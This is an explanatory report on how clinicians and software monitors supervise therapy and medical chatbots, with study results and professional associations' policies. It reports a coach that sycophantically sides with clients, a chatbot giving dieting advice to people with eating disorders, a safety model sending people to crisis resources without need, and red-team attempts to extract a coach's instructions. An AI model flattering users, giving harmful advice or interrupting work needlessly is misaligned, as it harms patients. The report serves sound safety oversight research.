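### Five points at which a clinician can review the work

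The timing of a clinician's review determines whether it can stop a harmful reply or only deal with the consequences.

| Point of review | What it can prevent | What it can only repair | Delay for the patient | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-delivery review | A harmful reply, if the clinician notices the problem | Errors that the clinician approves | Every reply waits for a clinician | Very high, since someone must check each message |
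| Live monitoring | The next harmful reply; a patient leaving the chat in danger without help | The reply that the patient has just read | None unless the clinician steps in | Very high, since someone must be there throughout |
| Escalation of flagged cases | Further harm after the alert | Anything before the alert; missed cases get no review | None without a flag; a flagged patient may have to wait for a person | Depends on the number of flags and the hours of cover |
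| Retrospective review | The same problem in later conversations | Everything in the conversation | None | High if clinicians read every transcript, but they can choose when |
| Sampling | Faults that recur across patients, once developers fix them | Harm to patients in the sample; other patients get no individual review | None | As much or as little as the service chooses |

Pre-delivery review offers the most protection but causes the most delay. Vedadi and colleagues reduced the delay by separating the conversation from the advice. Their chatbot, g-AMIE, interviews the patient without waiting for a physician, but the patient gets a diagnosis and plan only after a physician has approved them. In 60 simulated cases, reviewing g-AMIE's work took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The physicians sent the draft message, sometimes after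 editing it, in 93% of cases. Editing did not improve the quality of the diagnosis in 93% of cases, including the 22% of cases in which it made the diagnosis worse.

Holding back an AI's clinical advice until a clinician approves it suits medicine better than therapy. A diagnosis comes at the end of a consultation and can often wait a few hours. In therapy, the conversation is the treatment, so a chatbot that needed approval for everything therapeutic could say very little. Prior approval is more practical for material the patient doesn't need immediately, such as a worksheet or a plan for the coming week.

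When Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE with real patients, a physician monitored each of 100 chats live by watching the patient's shared screen over a video call. The physician had to stop the chat if there was an immediate concern about harm to the patient or someone else, if AMIE caused significant distress, if the physician saw a potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. No physician had to stop a chat. Supervisors spoke to patients about the content three times, once to correct AMIE after it described a past operation as upcoming. They also held a debriefing after every chat.

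None of the 100 chats was stopped, which is a good result but statistically compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. The patients also knew that a physician was watching, which may have changed what they typed. Brodeur and colleagues describe this kind of supervision as resource intensive, though they think it could serve as a gold standard. It required one physician per patient and a laptop or desktop computer, and device problems prevented roughly 7% of enrolled patients from finishing.

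In a looser form of live monitoring, clinicians look in when they choose. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* describes a pilot in which students in group cognitive behavioural therapy also used a chatbot. Therapists could monitor the exchanges, and the software would flag any mention of self-harm or abuse for immediate follow-up. No alerts occurred, so the pilot did not test the follow-up. This arrangement costs much less than continuous observation, but a therapist may not be looking when a problem arises.

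Alan, a French health insurer, supervises its chatbot, Mo, in a way that falls between live monitoring and retrospective review. Members can message a doctor through an app, and since 2024 some of them have talked to Mo first. According to Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues (2024) in *Conversational Medical AI*, a physician must rate each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes of its being sent and can stop Mo at any time. A physician who hides a bad message must take over the conversation. Even when nothing goes wrong, the physician must check in with the patient at the end.

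Over three weeks, physicians rated 45 of Mo's 1,265 messages as poor and hid another three. They judged no conversation dangerous overall, but flagged one for potentially dangerous inaccuracies. Patients typically answered within about a minute, so in 15 minutes a patient could have read a bad message, replied to it and received several more. The physician's rating can't prevent the first mistake, but it limits how long the mistake goes uncorrected, and the physician can still correct it at the final check-in. Alan funded the study and employs five of its six authors, and the physicians who rated Mo also supervised it.

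Supervision is looser in some other medical systems that Brodeur and colleagues survey. Hippocratic AI's agents handle only low-risk tasks that involve no diagnosis, and they can hand a patient over to a nurse. In telehealth services, licensed clinicians have reviewed chatbot transcripts, and a physician must review any prescription before the patient gets it. Babylon's earlier triage system operated autonomously, which led to concerns about misdiagnosis. The survey also includes one mental health system, Therabot, whose trial staff monitored every response.

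These comparisons are of limited use for mental health because the closely supervised medical chatbots have avoided the conversations that a therapy chatbot has every day. Alan switches Mo off in psychological emergencies, and its software hands over to a human any conversation that shows signs of mental distress. Brodeur and colleagues excluded mental health complaints from their study because nobody had validated AMIE for them.

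Retrospective review and sampling do not make patients wait, but they depend on someone reading the transcripts. In the AMIE study, physicians were supposed to receive each transcript and a summary before seeing the patient. They reported in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned that they had not had a chance to read either. Research staff had to email them some of the transcripts, so better integration with the clinic's records might help. Busy therapists would face the same problem with a week of chats from each patient.

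### What Grow Therapy found

Grow Therapy builds several points of review into its between-session coach. Scult and colleagues divide the company's safeguards into preventive design, real-time monitoring and continuous evaluation. More than half of the providers in the company's network have at least one client who uses the coach.

Preventive design includes a good deal of testing before patients see a new version. Simulated clients hold long conversations with the coach to check how it responds as a situation changes. One simulated client asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals that he is taking more than the prescribed dose of his medication. Testers also try to trick the coach into acting as a therapist or revealing its instructions, and an outside security firm runs its own tests. A separate language model scores the results against a rubric written by the company's clinicians,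 and staff compare a sample of its scores with human ratings. The company then gives versions that pass to some patients and keeps other patients on the current version, so that it can compare the two.

Real-time monitoring, as the company describes it, looks mainly for signs of danger in what patients write, so it is less suited to catching bad advice from a coach when the patient is in no danger. In one of the company's mock conversations, a client complains that a friend uses bipolar disorder as an excuse to be mean, and the coach agrees, calls the situation unhealthy and encourages the client to end the friendship. Nothing the client writes suggests an emergency, but the automated evaluator rated the conversation "Unacceptable" for sycophancy, effectiveness and keeping to the role of a coach. It rated the coach's empathy "Good".

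Continuous evaluation is meant to find such problems. A language model scores every conversation, and psychologists and clinical social workers read a subset. They prioritize safety events, read more of the low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and include a random sample of unflagged ones. Reviewers found low quality about four times as often in conversations the model had scored low as in the others. The model is therefore good at directing reviewers to likely problems, but the ratio alone doesn't show how many bad conversations it misses. Most conversations are unflagged, so even a low rate of problems among them could add up to a large number.

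Scult and colleagues describe two changes that followed from human review. Reviewers noticed that the safety model was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources unnecessarily, so the company adjusted the thresholds. In later checks, the model made fewer needless interruptions and was no worse at detecting genuine concerns. Reviewers also found that the coach was taking clients' side in personal conflicts. The team traced this partly to the coach's memory. The more of the earlier conversation the model received, the more it adopted the client's view of other people. The company shortened that memory, and sycophancy scores improved.

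The second change is a good argument for having people read transcripts. A clinician reading a single reply might have seen only a sympathetic coach, and the safety model had no emergency to detect. Someone had to notice the pattern over many turns before engineers could fix it for every patient. A coach that remembers less could forget something important the patient said earlier, but Scult and colleagues don't report whether that happened.

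They also give no figures for the size of either improvement, the sensitivity of the safety model, the number of alerts or how quickly therapists responded to them. They do report that clients' language became more positive or hopeful in 61.9% of conversations, and that in 64.9% clients expressed more motivation or readiness to act at the end than at the start. A language model made these judgements from the text, and there was no comparison group, so these results are weak evidence that clients got better.

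All five authors have ties to Grow Therapy. Three are employees, one is an adviser, and one is collaborating with the company on research. They argue that clinicians can't feasibly review every message and that people become poor monitors when errors are rare. The company would have to pay for the reviewers, so it has an obvious interest in that conclusion. But Olisaeloka and colleagues, a university group, also considered manual review of every interaction unlikely to scale. They suggest using software to select conversations for human review, which is roughly what Grow Therapy does.

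### How well the software detects risk

A system that relies on escalation can work only as well as its detector identifies risk. Sensitivity is the share of genuine risk cases that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. Developers can change the alert threshold to raise one, but this usually lowers the other.

In *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026) measured both for a monitor called ASTRA. It runs OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5-Chat with a prompt written by clinicians, and works independently of the chatbot it checks. Three licensed clinicians wrote 100 artificial therapy conversations, with risks ranging from a detailed suicide plan to a passing remark that life is pointless. ASTRA checked them for eight kinds of problem, four in the user's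 behaviour and four in the AI therapist's. Two human raters did the same, and a third settled their disagreements.

ASTRA found every conversation in which the user indicated thoughts of self-harm and raised no false alarms in that category. There were only about twenty such conversations, so its true sensitivity could be as low as 84%. ASTRA was worse at judging the AI therapist. It detected 74% of the therapist's bad responses to thoughts of self-harm and 68% of the therapist's rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate remarks.

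Small changes to a monitor also need testing. After the first 50 conversations, Szoke and colleagues expanded ASTRA's instructions to cover potential harm to minors and tested the new version on the other 50. Sensitivity to inappropriate remarks by the therapist dropped from 79% to 55%. The numbers are small and the conversations were different, so the drop may be due to chance. But a developer who updated the instructions without repeating the test would have missed it.

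ASTRA evaluated complete conversations. A detector working during a chat has only what the patient has typed so far, and real patients may be harder to assess than characters in a clinician's script. The results are most relevant to retrospective review, where software can help select transcripts for a person to read.

Spring Health tested live alerts in a two-week pilot with 125 adults who had anxiety or depression. A classifier monitored their conversations and alerted study clinicians when it detected possible harm to the user, to others or from others. Graupensperger and colleagues report that ten people (8%) triggered one alert each. Clinicians reviewed all ten transcripts within two hours and decided that none required a phone call. Five alerts concerned self-harm, but none of these users had expressed suicidal thoughts. They had written about subjects such as a fear of dying during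 a panic attack or feeling like a burden. The other five alerts concerned matters such as ordinary conflicts with other people.

Spring Health had set the classifier to be sensitive, so false alarms were to be expected. The pilot shows that a small team can respond quickly to a handful of alerts. It provides almost no information about whether the classifier would catch a suicidal patient, because the company had excluded people with recent suicidal thoughts. All of the authors work for Spring Health.

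### How much work the reviewers would have

Services rely on detectors despite their errors because detectors reduce the number of conversations clinicians have to review. Suppose, for illustration, that a service handles 10,000 conversations a week, somewhat more than Grow Therapy's average of roughly 8,000, and that 1% of them contain a disclosure of risk. A detector with 90% sensitivity would flag 90 of those 100 conversations and miss 10. With 95% specificity, it would also flag 495 of the other 9,900. Clinicians would then review 585 conversations instead of all 10,000, and about one in six or seven of those flagged would contain a disclosure of risk.

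Reviewing the flags at five minutes each would take about 49 hours a week, a little more than one full-time job. Reading all 10,000 conversations at the same pace would take about 833 hours, or the work of around 21 people. Monitoring them live, one-to-one, would take more than 3,300 hours a week if each lasted roughly 20 minutes, the typical session length for Spring Health's users.

The workload depends heavily on the detector's settings. In each row of this table, the service still has 10,000 conversations and 100 disclosures.

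| Sensitivity | Specificity | Genuine flags | False flags | Missed disclosures | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 90 | 495 | 10 | 49 |
| 90% | 99% | 90 | 99 | 10 | 16 |
| 99% | 85% | 99 | 1,485 | 1 | 132 |

In the last row, the service catches nine more disclosures than in the first and uses 83 more hours of review, or about nine hours for each additional disclosure. Many clinicians would consider that worthwhile if the disclosures concerned suicide. But if every flag pauses the conversation, patients who are in no danger would also be interrupted more often. The middle row may be closer to what happens with low-risk users. Spring Health had ten alerts in roughly 900 sessions, or about 1%, although its classifier may have missed some cases.

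These figures cover only the time spent reading. If each of the 90 genuine flags in the first row led to half an hour of phone calls and notes, that would add 45 hours and nearly double the work. Reviewing every flag within two hours, day or night, would also require someone on duty or on call for all 168 hours of the week, even though the reading takes only 49.

Random sampling would do little for the ten patients whom the detector missed. Their conversations would be among the 9,415 that it didn't flag. A clinician who spent almost 42 hours a week reading 500 of those would find about one missed disclosure every two weeks. After several months, the service could estimate reasonably well how often its detector fails and adjust it, but by then nearly all of the patients it had missed would have gone without a review.

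## What medical and psychiatric associations say

The cost of supervision depends on how much clinicians have to review, and professional associations could set a minimum amount of review. The AMA, the American Psychiatric Association and the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry all want clinicians' judgement to take precedence over software, but they say little about how much review this requires.

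Medical and psychiatric associations' documents are not law. When the AMA's House of Delegates adopts a policy, it commits the association to lobby for a position, but physicians can practise without joining. The American Psychiatric Association's position statements are its official policy, approved by its Assembly and Board of Trustees. The associations also write to legislators, advise regulators and publish articles for members, and some of these are more detailed than the formal policies.

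### Support for clinicians, not a replacement

The AMA has used the term "augmented intelligence" since its first policy on the subject, in 2018. In June 2026 its delegates adopted policies under which AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker, according to an AMA press release. (The association uses "assistive" more loosely here than in its billing codes.)

The main text for psychiatrists is the American Psychiatric Association's *Position Statement on the Role of Augmented Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (2024), which the Assembly approved in February and the Board in March. Its first point is that AI should augment treatment and not replace clinicians. The association sees opportunities in software that documents care, suggests care plans, identifies possible diagnoses and risks from medical records, automates parts of billing or detects medical errors. It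 also lists uses that carry a high or unacceptable risk, especially with generative AI. These include automated diagnosis from medical records, automated treatment planning, AI that replicates human speech (such as chatbots), and "digital phenotyping", which uses data that patients generate, such as their social media activity, to produce diagnoses or risk scores.

Using software to identify a possible diagnosis from a patient's record counts as an opportunity, but letting it make the diagnosis from the same record counts as a high or unacceptable risk. The difference is presumably whether a psychiatrist decides on the diagnosis. The entry for chatbots doesn't depend on who decides. Taken literally, it covers a chatbot that reminds patients of appointments as well as an AI therapist.

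The association wants developers to label AI systems and rate their risk to patients as minimal, medium, high or unacceptable. It cites the European Union's AI Act as an example of a law tying the amount of oversight to the level of risk. But the association doesn't say who would assign the labels or what a psychiatrist would have to do differently with a high-risk system. The omission matters most for chatbots, because "high or unacceptable" could mean that psychiatrists should supervise them closely or that they shouldn't use them.

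The German psychiatric association DGPPN published a position paper on 3 November 2026. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Psychiater setzen sich für Standards beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz ein* (2026) reports that the association thinks AI can improve diagnosis, therapy and administration if the systems are safe, effective and designed specifically for people with mental illness. The last condition would rule out general-purpose chatbots. Peter Zwanzger, head of the association's digital psychiatry section, said that data from smartwatches and other sensors could help reveal a crisis or relapse earlier. The American psychiatrists would probably class some of this as digital phenotyping, so the two associations may disagree about the same technique.

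### A bar on chatbots that diagnose or treat

The AMA has gone further on chatbots than the psychiatrists did in 2024. On 22 April 2026, its chief executive, John Whyte, wrote to the leaders of three congressional caucuses on AI or digital health, Medical Economics reported. In *AI chatbots and mental health*, an article on the AMA's website, Henry writes that the association wants Congress to prohibit chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental health conditions, for example by offering a diagnosis of anxiety or depression or by recommending medication.

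Other accounts make the AMA's request sound less absolute. Healthcare Dive reports that the association wants chatbots that diagnose or treat to undergo FDA review as medical devices. *AMA urges Congress to regulate chatbot use in mental health care* quotes a statement about treating mental health conditions "without regulatory due diligence". The AMA therefore seems to want a ban that a product could escape by passing review, which would be much less restrictive than a permanent one. It also told legislators that well-designed tools built for mental health care could be valuable, since many patients can't find or afford a clinician.

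As Henry describes it, the ban has no exception for chatbots supervised by a clinician. A chatbot that a therapist assigned to treat a patient's depression would face the same restriction as one anybody could download, even if the therapist read every transcript. The AMA does want chatbots to disclose whether a human oversees them, but a company could comply by disclosing that there is no oversight.

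It is also unclear how much therapy counts as treatment. Grow Therapy's between-session coach avoids both of Henry's examples, yet it uses techniques that therapists use. Medical Economics describes a broader test, under which the FDA would step in when a chatbot's output functions as clinical care rather than general information. A question that helps a patient re-examine a distressing thought could meet that test. Healthcare Dive reports that the AMA is concerned that generative chatbots can shift from casual conversation to therapeutic guidance within a single interaction. A rule based on the developer's intent would miss that shift.

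Some requests in the letters would also affect supervised systems. The AMA wants every chatbot to identify suicidal thoughts reliably and refer users to help at once. Henry gives no acceptable rate of missed cases or false alarms. TechTarget's *AMA urges greater oversight of AI mental health chatbots* adds that Congress should require continuing safety monitoring of health chatbots. The AMA also wants limits on how long companies keep sensitive information, and it wants users to really be able to delete their conversations. Monitoring and deletion are both reasonable requests, but they conflict because a clinician can't review a transcript that the patient or the company has deleted.

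TechTarget also reports that 58% of Americans who used AI for mental health care did not follow up with a provider. Some of them may not have needed to. The rest had no supervising clinician, so only rules on the product itself could protect them.

The American Psychiatric Association took a different approach when it addressed the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee on 6 November 2025, five months before the AMA's letters. In the slides for that presentation, *Patient-Provider Considerations in the Use of Gen AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health*, Trainum (2025) listed direct therapy, diagnosis and clinical support as applications of generative AI, and did not ask for a ban. She recommended that regulators "mandate clinical involvement in high-risk contexts" and consider requiring a human in the loop. She also wanted a standard "facts label" for AI tools, monitoring after release and, because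 current research does not generalise, larger controlled studies.

This was more specific than the 2024 position statement, which called oversight critical but did not ask anyone to require it. Trainum also proposed sorting risk by patient population and clinical use, so the same chatbot could be low-risk for one patient and high-risk for another. That suits therapy better than a single label for all chatbots. But the slides define neither "clinical involvement" nor "high-risk contexts". "Clinical involvement" could cover anything from a psychiatrist prescribing an app and never looking at it again to one watching every session.

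The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry's *Policy Statement on the Role of AI* (2026), which the academy's Council approved in June, doesn't mention chatbots. Child psychiatrists have particular reason to worry about them, since their patients are young and many already use AI. The academy wants state and federal rules to ensure that automated decisions do not reduce needed care, systematically withhold it or override clinical judgement. This wording applies at least as well to an insurer's algorithm as to software that talks to a child. The academy also recommends that physicians and health systems tell patients and families when they use AI, and that developers test systems in varied real-world settings and improve them with feedback from expert clinicians. It disclosed that AI had assisted in writing the statement.

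### Who directs the software

In June 2026, the AMA's delegates told the association to lobby for rules on autonomous and semiautonomous AI in diagnosis, prescribing, care management and other functions, according to Henry (2026) in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*. The tools would have to work within a physician-led team and "be used at the direction of the treating physician", and their developers would need auditable data on safety and efficacy. The Texas delegation brought the resolution to the AMA, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*.

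This policy may conflict with the April letters. A psychiatrist who directs a patient to a chatbot that treats depression would satisfy the June requirement about physicians, but the ban the AMA proposed in April would still cover the chatbot unless it had passed FDA review. The policy also does not define "at the direction of," which could mean a single prescription, after which the software works alone, or continuous control of the software.

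Another reason the policy fits psychotherapy poorly is that psychologists, counsellors and clinical social workers provide much of the therapy in the United States, and many of their patients have no physician treating their mental health. Read strictly, the policy would prevent a psychologist from using an autonomous tool unless a physician directed it. The delegates may have had hospitals in mind, but the AMA also regards physicians as uniquely qualified to lead care teams and has a professional interest in rules that put them in charge.

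Utah is already testing autonomous prescribing. Whyte responded after the June meeting with a Salt Lake Tribune opinion piece calling for "meaningful oversight" of technologies that influence care. The delegates also asked the AMA to study how regulators might license autonomous AI that performs clinical functions. Licensing software would be a large change from the present system, in which licences are held by people, who can lose them.

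Four months later, on 13 October 2026, the AMA released a framework that makes oversight of AI agents with clinical functions depend on their record. Kallur summarises the framework in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. Its central idea is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence" and maintained through performance. Health care providers first identify what the software does, for whom and in what setting. They then examine the evidence that it works and the consequences if it fails. On that basis, they decide what it may do and how much oversight it needs, and assign responsibility for the results. They should reassess the evidence and the oversight frequently.

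This resembles how a supervisor checks a trainee's work less closely as the trainee improves. Unlike the June policy, the framework allows oversight to decrease as well as increase, and lets it be "human or institutional", so a clinic's monitoring committee might do work that would otherwise fall to the treating physician. For a therapy service, this is more practical than requiring one physician to direct everything, but it depends on the service judging its own evidence honestly. A company could save money by deciding that its chatbot needs less oversight. Kallur notes that the framework is not binding on providers, though they may find it a useful template.

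In a viewpoint in the journal JAMA, described in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, some researchers expect AI alone to do better at "cognitive medical functions" than physicians, or than physicians working with AI. They argue that models are improving while physicians who rely on AI may lose their skills. If the researchers are right, requiring a physician's direction could make care worse. Two of them have a financial interest in the prediction. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla founded the investment firm Khosla Ventures.

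The prediction concerns tasks such as diagnosis, so it is weaker for therapy, where the relationship with the clinician may be part of the treatment. Marketa Wills, chief executive of the American Psychiatric Association, said in an interview with the AMA that AI cannot replace the human connection between doctor and patient, which she considers especially important in mental health (Zarefsky, *AI in psychiatry will help, but is not a substitute for physicians*). Her argument supports keeping a human therapist, but it does not show that having a clinician read a chatbot's transcripts makes the chatbot safer, because that clinician may have little contact with the patient.

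In a separate framework with the Digital Medicine Society, also covered by TechTarget, the AMA says that physicians should help define which tasks they must keep. It states that the aim is "not to preserve every task physicians perform today".

### When, how much and with what training

The American Psychiatric Association's *The Basics of Augmented Intelligence* gives the clearest instruction to review AI output, although it is the least official of the documents. The undated article for members, apparently from 2023, tells physicians to review any result "carefully and thoroughly" before they use it in a treatment plan. It also warns about automation bias and says physicians should stay sceptical of AI output and remain responsible for clinical outcomes even when they use AI guidance. A disclaimer says the article does not state the association's position on AI.

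The rule works for a draft note or a suggested diagnosis, but not for a chatbot's replies, which reach the patient before a clinician sees them. In the same article, the association calls AI "a tool, not a therapy" and urges caution about therapy chatbots because they lacked evidence of safety and effectiveness. Its examples include an eating disorders chatbot that gave dieting advice. The association also recommends telling patients when AI has drafted a message, but a therapist could do this and still send the draft unread.

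The table compares what the main American texts require.

| Text | Status | When a clinician must review | How much | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Psychiatric Association, article for members (about 2023) | Advice, not the association's position | Before using the output in a treatment plan | Every result | No requirement |
| American Psychiatric Association, position statement (March 2024) | Official policy | No rule | No rule | No requirement |
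| American Psychiatric Association, FDA presentation (November 2025) | Advice to a regulator | In "high-risk contexts" | No rule | No requirement |
| AMA, House of Delegates (June 2026) | Policy that directs lobbying | No rule; the treating physician directs autonomous tools | No rule | "Highly recommended" before using AI in medical records |
| American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry (June 2026) | Policy statement | No rule | No rule | Asks for public funding of clinicians' education |
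| AMA, governance framework (October 2026) | Voluntary guidance | Providers decide, based on evidence and risk | Providers decide | None in Kallur's summary |

The associations have good reasons to avoid a single number. Reading every message might be sensible for a new chatbot but a poor use of time for a scripted breathing exercise, and most of these texts cover all of medicine or psychiatry. The associations could still set minimums for different levels of risk, and the psychiatrists could attach theirs to the four labels they already have.

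In June 2026, the AMA's delegates also took a precise position on the algorithms that insurers use to review and deny claims. The association will lobby for audits of these tools at least once a year, and again after any material change to the model, its training data or the relevant clinical guidelines. The same schedule would suit therapy chatbots, whose developers also change their models and instructions, but the delegates applied it only to insurers' tools.

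The AMA recommends that physicians learn about the benefits and possible harms of AI-generated documents before they use AI in medical records. The AMA's *Boost health AI training across medical education continuum* describes a policy, adopted at an interim meeting, to develop model learning objectives for medical education. These may help physicians recognise invented facts in a note. None of the texts in the table describes training in the other skills needed to review a therapy chatbot, such as noticing sycophancy that builds up over several weeks.

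An earlier AMA policy could make some reviews easier. It calls for clinical AI tools to explain their output so that physicians can interpret and act on it, according to Healthcare News' *AMA Adopts Policy Aimed at Ensuring Transparency in AI Tools*. Explanations are most useful when the software recommends something specific, such as a drug. A clinician reviewing a long conversation needs to know how the replies affected the patient, and an explanation of each reply would give the clinician more to read.

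### What developer liability adds

In their 2024 statement, the psychiatrists say that AI systems should incorporate evidence-based practices and standards of care, and that developers should be liable for injuries that result from their failure to ensure this. A purely clinician-centred model would lack this demand. A clinician who finds a bad reply can repair the damage with one patient, while the developer can change the software for everyone. Grow Therapy's coach, for example, had been taking clients' side in personal conflicts, partly because of how the company had designed its memory, and no individual therapist could have fixed that. Liability would give developers a financial reason to look for such faults before they hurt a patient.

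The psychiatrists' wording covers only some failures. A chatbot might follow a recognised treatment correctly but miss a patient's suicidal thoughts because its risk detector failed, and it is debatable whether that counts as neglect of evidence-based practice. The AMA's earlier policy, from 2019, is clearer on this point. Nashville Medical News reports that, under the policy, developers of autonomous clinical systems must accept liability for harm directly caused by system failure or misdiagnosis, and that an employer or insurer that requires a clinician to use AI should bear the liability.

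On 29 October 2026, the AMA released a liability framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, describes the framework as a more detailed sequel to the association's guidance on governance. Bruce reports that it also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, contract terms under which one party agrees to cover another's losses. A therapist who has agreed to cover a vendor's losses may end up paying for an injury even though the law holds the vendor liable.

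A developer sued over a supervised AI system could argue that the clinician had access to the transcripts and should have caught the problem. This argument gets stronger as the clinician's formal responsibility grows. Under the AMA's governance framework, accountability would depend on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. By that standard, a therapist who had access to thousands of messages but no time to read them should carry less responsibility than her access suggests.

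On 9 November 2026, the AMA's House of Delegates adopted a policy on liability for defective clinical AI products. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the policy calls for liability to rest with the vendor, manufacturer or distributor. This would favour physicians, who have an obvious interest in the outcome. It is also hard to say when a generative chatbot is defective, since its answers to the same question vary.

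The same policy commits the AMA to seek protection for physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its recommendation. This could make supervision more effective, because a reviewer who fears a lawsuit for overruling the software has a reason to approve whatever it produces. But a law that protected every refusal to follow AI advice could also protect a psychiatrist who discharges a patient whom a program had correctly flagged as at high risk of suicide, unless the legislature made clear that the psychiatrist must still meet the ordinary standard of care.

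## What psychology, counselling and social work bodies say

Psychology associations agree with medical associations that software should not replace clinicians. They explain in more detail how a therapist should handle a tool's output or a patient's use of a chatbot, but nearly all of this is advice. An association can enforce only its code of ethics against its members, and the American associations of psychologists and counsellors were still revising theirs in 2026.

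### Guidance for psychologists, the public and patients

In June 2025 the American Psychological Association published *Ethical guidance for AI in the professional practice of health service psychology*. It is for psychologists who assess and treat patients, and it covers AI tools that help them with clinical decisions, documentation or "patient engagement". According to a summary of the guidance, psychologists who use AI have a duty to put patients' safety first, protect privacy, promote equity and stay competent. Cooper, Ardalan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy*, add that the guidance leaves decisions to humans however sophisticated the tool is. They also point out that the association has no formal guidelines on AI. It reserves the term "guidelines" for documents that its Council of Representatives has approved.

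Human control over decisions is straightforward for a diagnosis, which a psychologist can refuse to sign, but it is much less clear what it means when a chatbot answers a question before the psychologist knows it was asked. In a December 2025 statement reproduced in the workshop handout *Ethical Uses of AI* (2026), Arthur Evans, the association's chief executive, defended human oversight on the ground that patients need to trust their provider to find and reduce the risks of these tools. His reasoning depends on the provider having some way to find those risks.

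The American Psychological Association's November 2025 health advisory covers technologies that companies market to consumers, whether or not a health provider oversees their use. These are general-purpose chatbots, wellness apps with generative AI and wellness apps without AI. The advisory excludes administrative tools for providers, clinical decision support, wearables, ordinary telehealth and regulated digital therapeutics, such as FDA-approved apps.

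The advisory's main recommendation is that chatbots and wellness apps may be a suitable supplement to an ongoing therapeutic relationship but not a substitute for one. Its exclusions leave out some supervised systems, such as Rejoyn, an FDA-cleared depression app, when a psychiatrist prescribes it, and software that suggests a diagnosis to a psychologist. The advisory probably covers Grow Therapy's between-session coach as a wellness app, and the coach would meet the recommendation because its users already have a therapist.

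A chatbot can be an adjunct to therapy without being supervised, as when a patient sees a therapist every Thursday and talks to ChatGPT every night, but the therapist never reads the conversations. The American Psychological Association asks clinicians to deal with this mainly by talking to the patient. They should ask about chatbot use without waiting for the patient to mention it, agree on uses that fit the treatment plan, and check in regularly about any advice the patient has received. For example, a patient with social anxiety might practise introductions with a chatbot, as long as the therapist reminds her that she must eventually try them with people. Clinicians should also keep monitoring especially vulnerable patients, such as someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder who repeatedly asks a chatbot for reassurance.

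Under this arrangement the therapist knows only what the patient reports. A supervisor who relies on a trainee's notes has a similar problem, but the trainee has some training in what to report. Patients may not mention the chatbot at all. Cooper and colleagues cite research in which many young people who used AI for their mental health had not told anyone, including medical providers they had seen in the previous six months.

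The American Psychological Association's advisory recommends that developers conduct ongoing human audits of a representative sample of interactions, and calls these audits "the only scalable way to monitor systemic risks". Such audits can miss problems outside the sample, and the advisory does not say how large the sample should be or whether the auditors should be clinicians. It also recommends independent audits of safety, effectiveness, bias and data security before any AI product for wellness or mental health reaches the public.

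The advisory recommends limiting a chatbot's memory so that users do not feel they have a continuous relationship with it. Grow Therapy also shortened its coach's memory, but to reduce sycophancy. The advisory does not discuss how much a chatbot should remember when a therapist assigns it to support a treatment plan over several weeks.

The American Psychological Association acknowledges in its advisory that little is known about supervised use. Its questions for researchers include how AI could improve care or shorten response times when humans supervise it, whether it can safely support people on long waiting lists, and what its absolute limits are in a crisis. The association also wants trials that compare these products with current evidence-based treatment, since a comparison with a waiting list shows only that a product is better than nothing.

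In June 2026 the American Psychological Association published a guide for patients, the *Guide to Navigating AI-Generated Advice Thoughtfully and Safely*. eMHIC's *APA Releases Practical Guide for Using AI Safely in Mental Health* summarises the uses the association considers reasonable, such as organising one's thoughts, exploring evidence-based coping strategies and preparing for an appointment. The association advises against relying on AI to diagnose a condition, interpret a psychological assessment, make a major life decision or get through a crisis. It also tells users to verify mental health information with a practitioner, ask for strategies that research supports, and prompt the chatbot to challenge their thinking.

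This leaves patients to do much of the checking that a supervising clinician would otherwise do. Asking a chatbot to disagree is sensible advice for someone who suspects he might be wrong, but someone convinced that his neighbours are spying on him has no reason to ask. In an American Psychological Association survey that spring, just over half of psychologists were comfortable with some patients using chatbots, but 93% had concerns about certain patients doing so, and 89% thought that chatbots might inadvertently encourage self-harm. A general guide can't decide which patients belong in which group, because that takes someone who knows them.

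### An ethics code still in draft

Members of the American Psychological Association must follow its Ethics Code. The code dates from 2002, and its most recent amendments took effect in 2017, well before generative chatbots became common. Its general duties, including competence, informed consent, confidentiality and avoiding harm, still apply to psychologists who use AI.

A draft revision of the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024) lists AI among the areas the code covers and adds a section of technology standards that would apply to all psychologists, whatever their work. It also covers the development of digital therapeutics and other mental health technology. Licensed clinical psychologists wrote the instructions for Grow Therapy's coach, and under this draft they would be accountable for that work as well as for what they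 do in sessions. The code would not apply to the company or its engineers.

The draft distinguishes principles, which are ideals, from standards, which the association can enforce. Under one principle, psychologists should contribute their expertise to technologies such as conversational AI and make reasonable efforts to ensure that the tools they build or use are consistent with the code. Only a breach of a standard could lead to a case before the ethics committee. Licensing boards can also adopt the code and apply it to psychologists who are not members.

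Much would depend on the word "reasonable", which the American Psychological Association defines as the prevailing judgement of psychologists doing similar work, given what they knew or should have known. If most psychologists who assign chatbots read very few transcripts, one who did the same could probably describe her supervision as reasonable. Requiring a minimum number of transcripts would prevent standards from slipping like this. But the drafters use words like "reasonable" partly to avoid rigid rules, and the right minimum might change as chatbots change.

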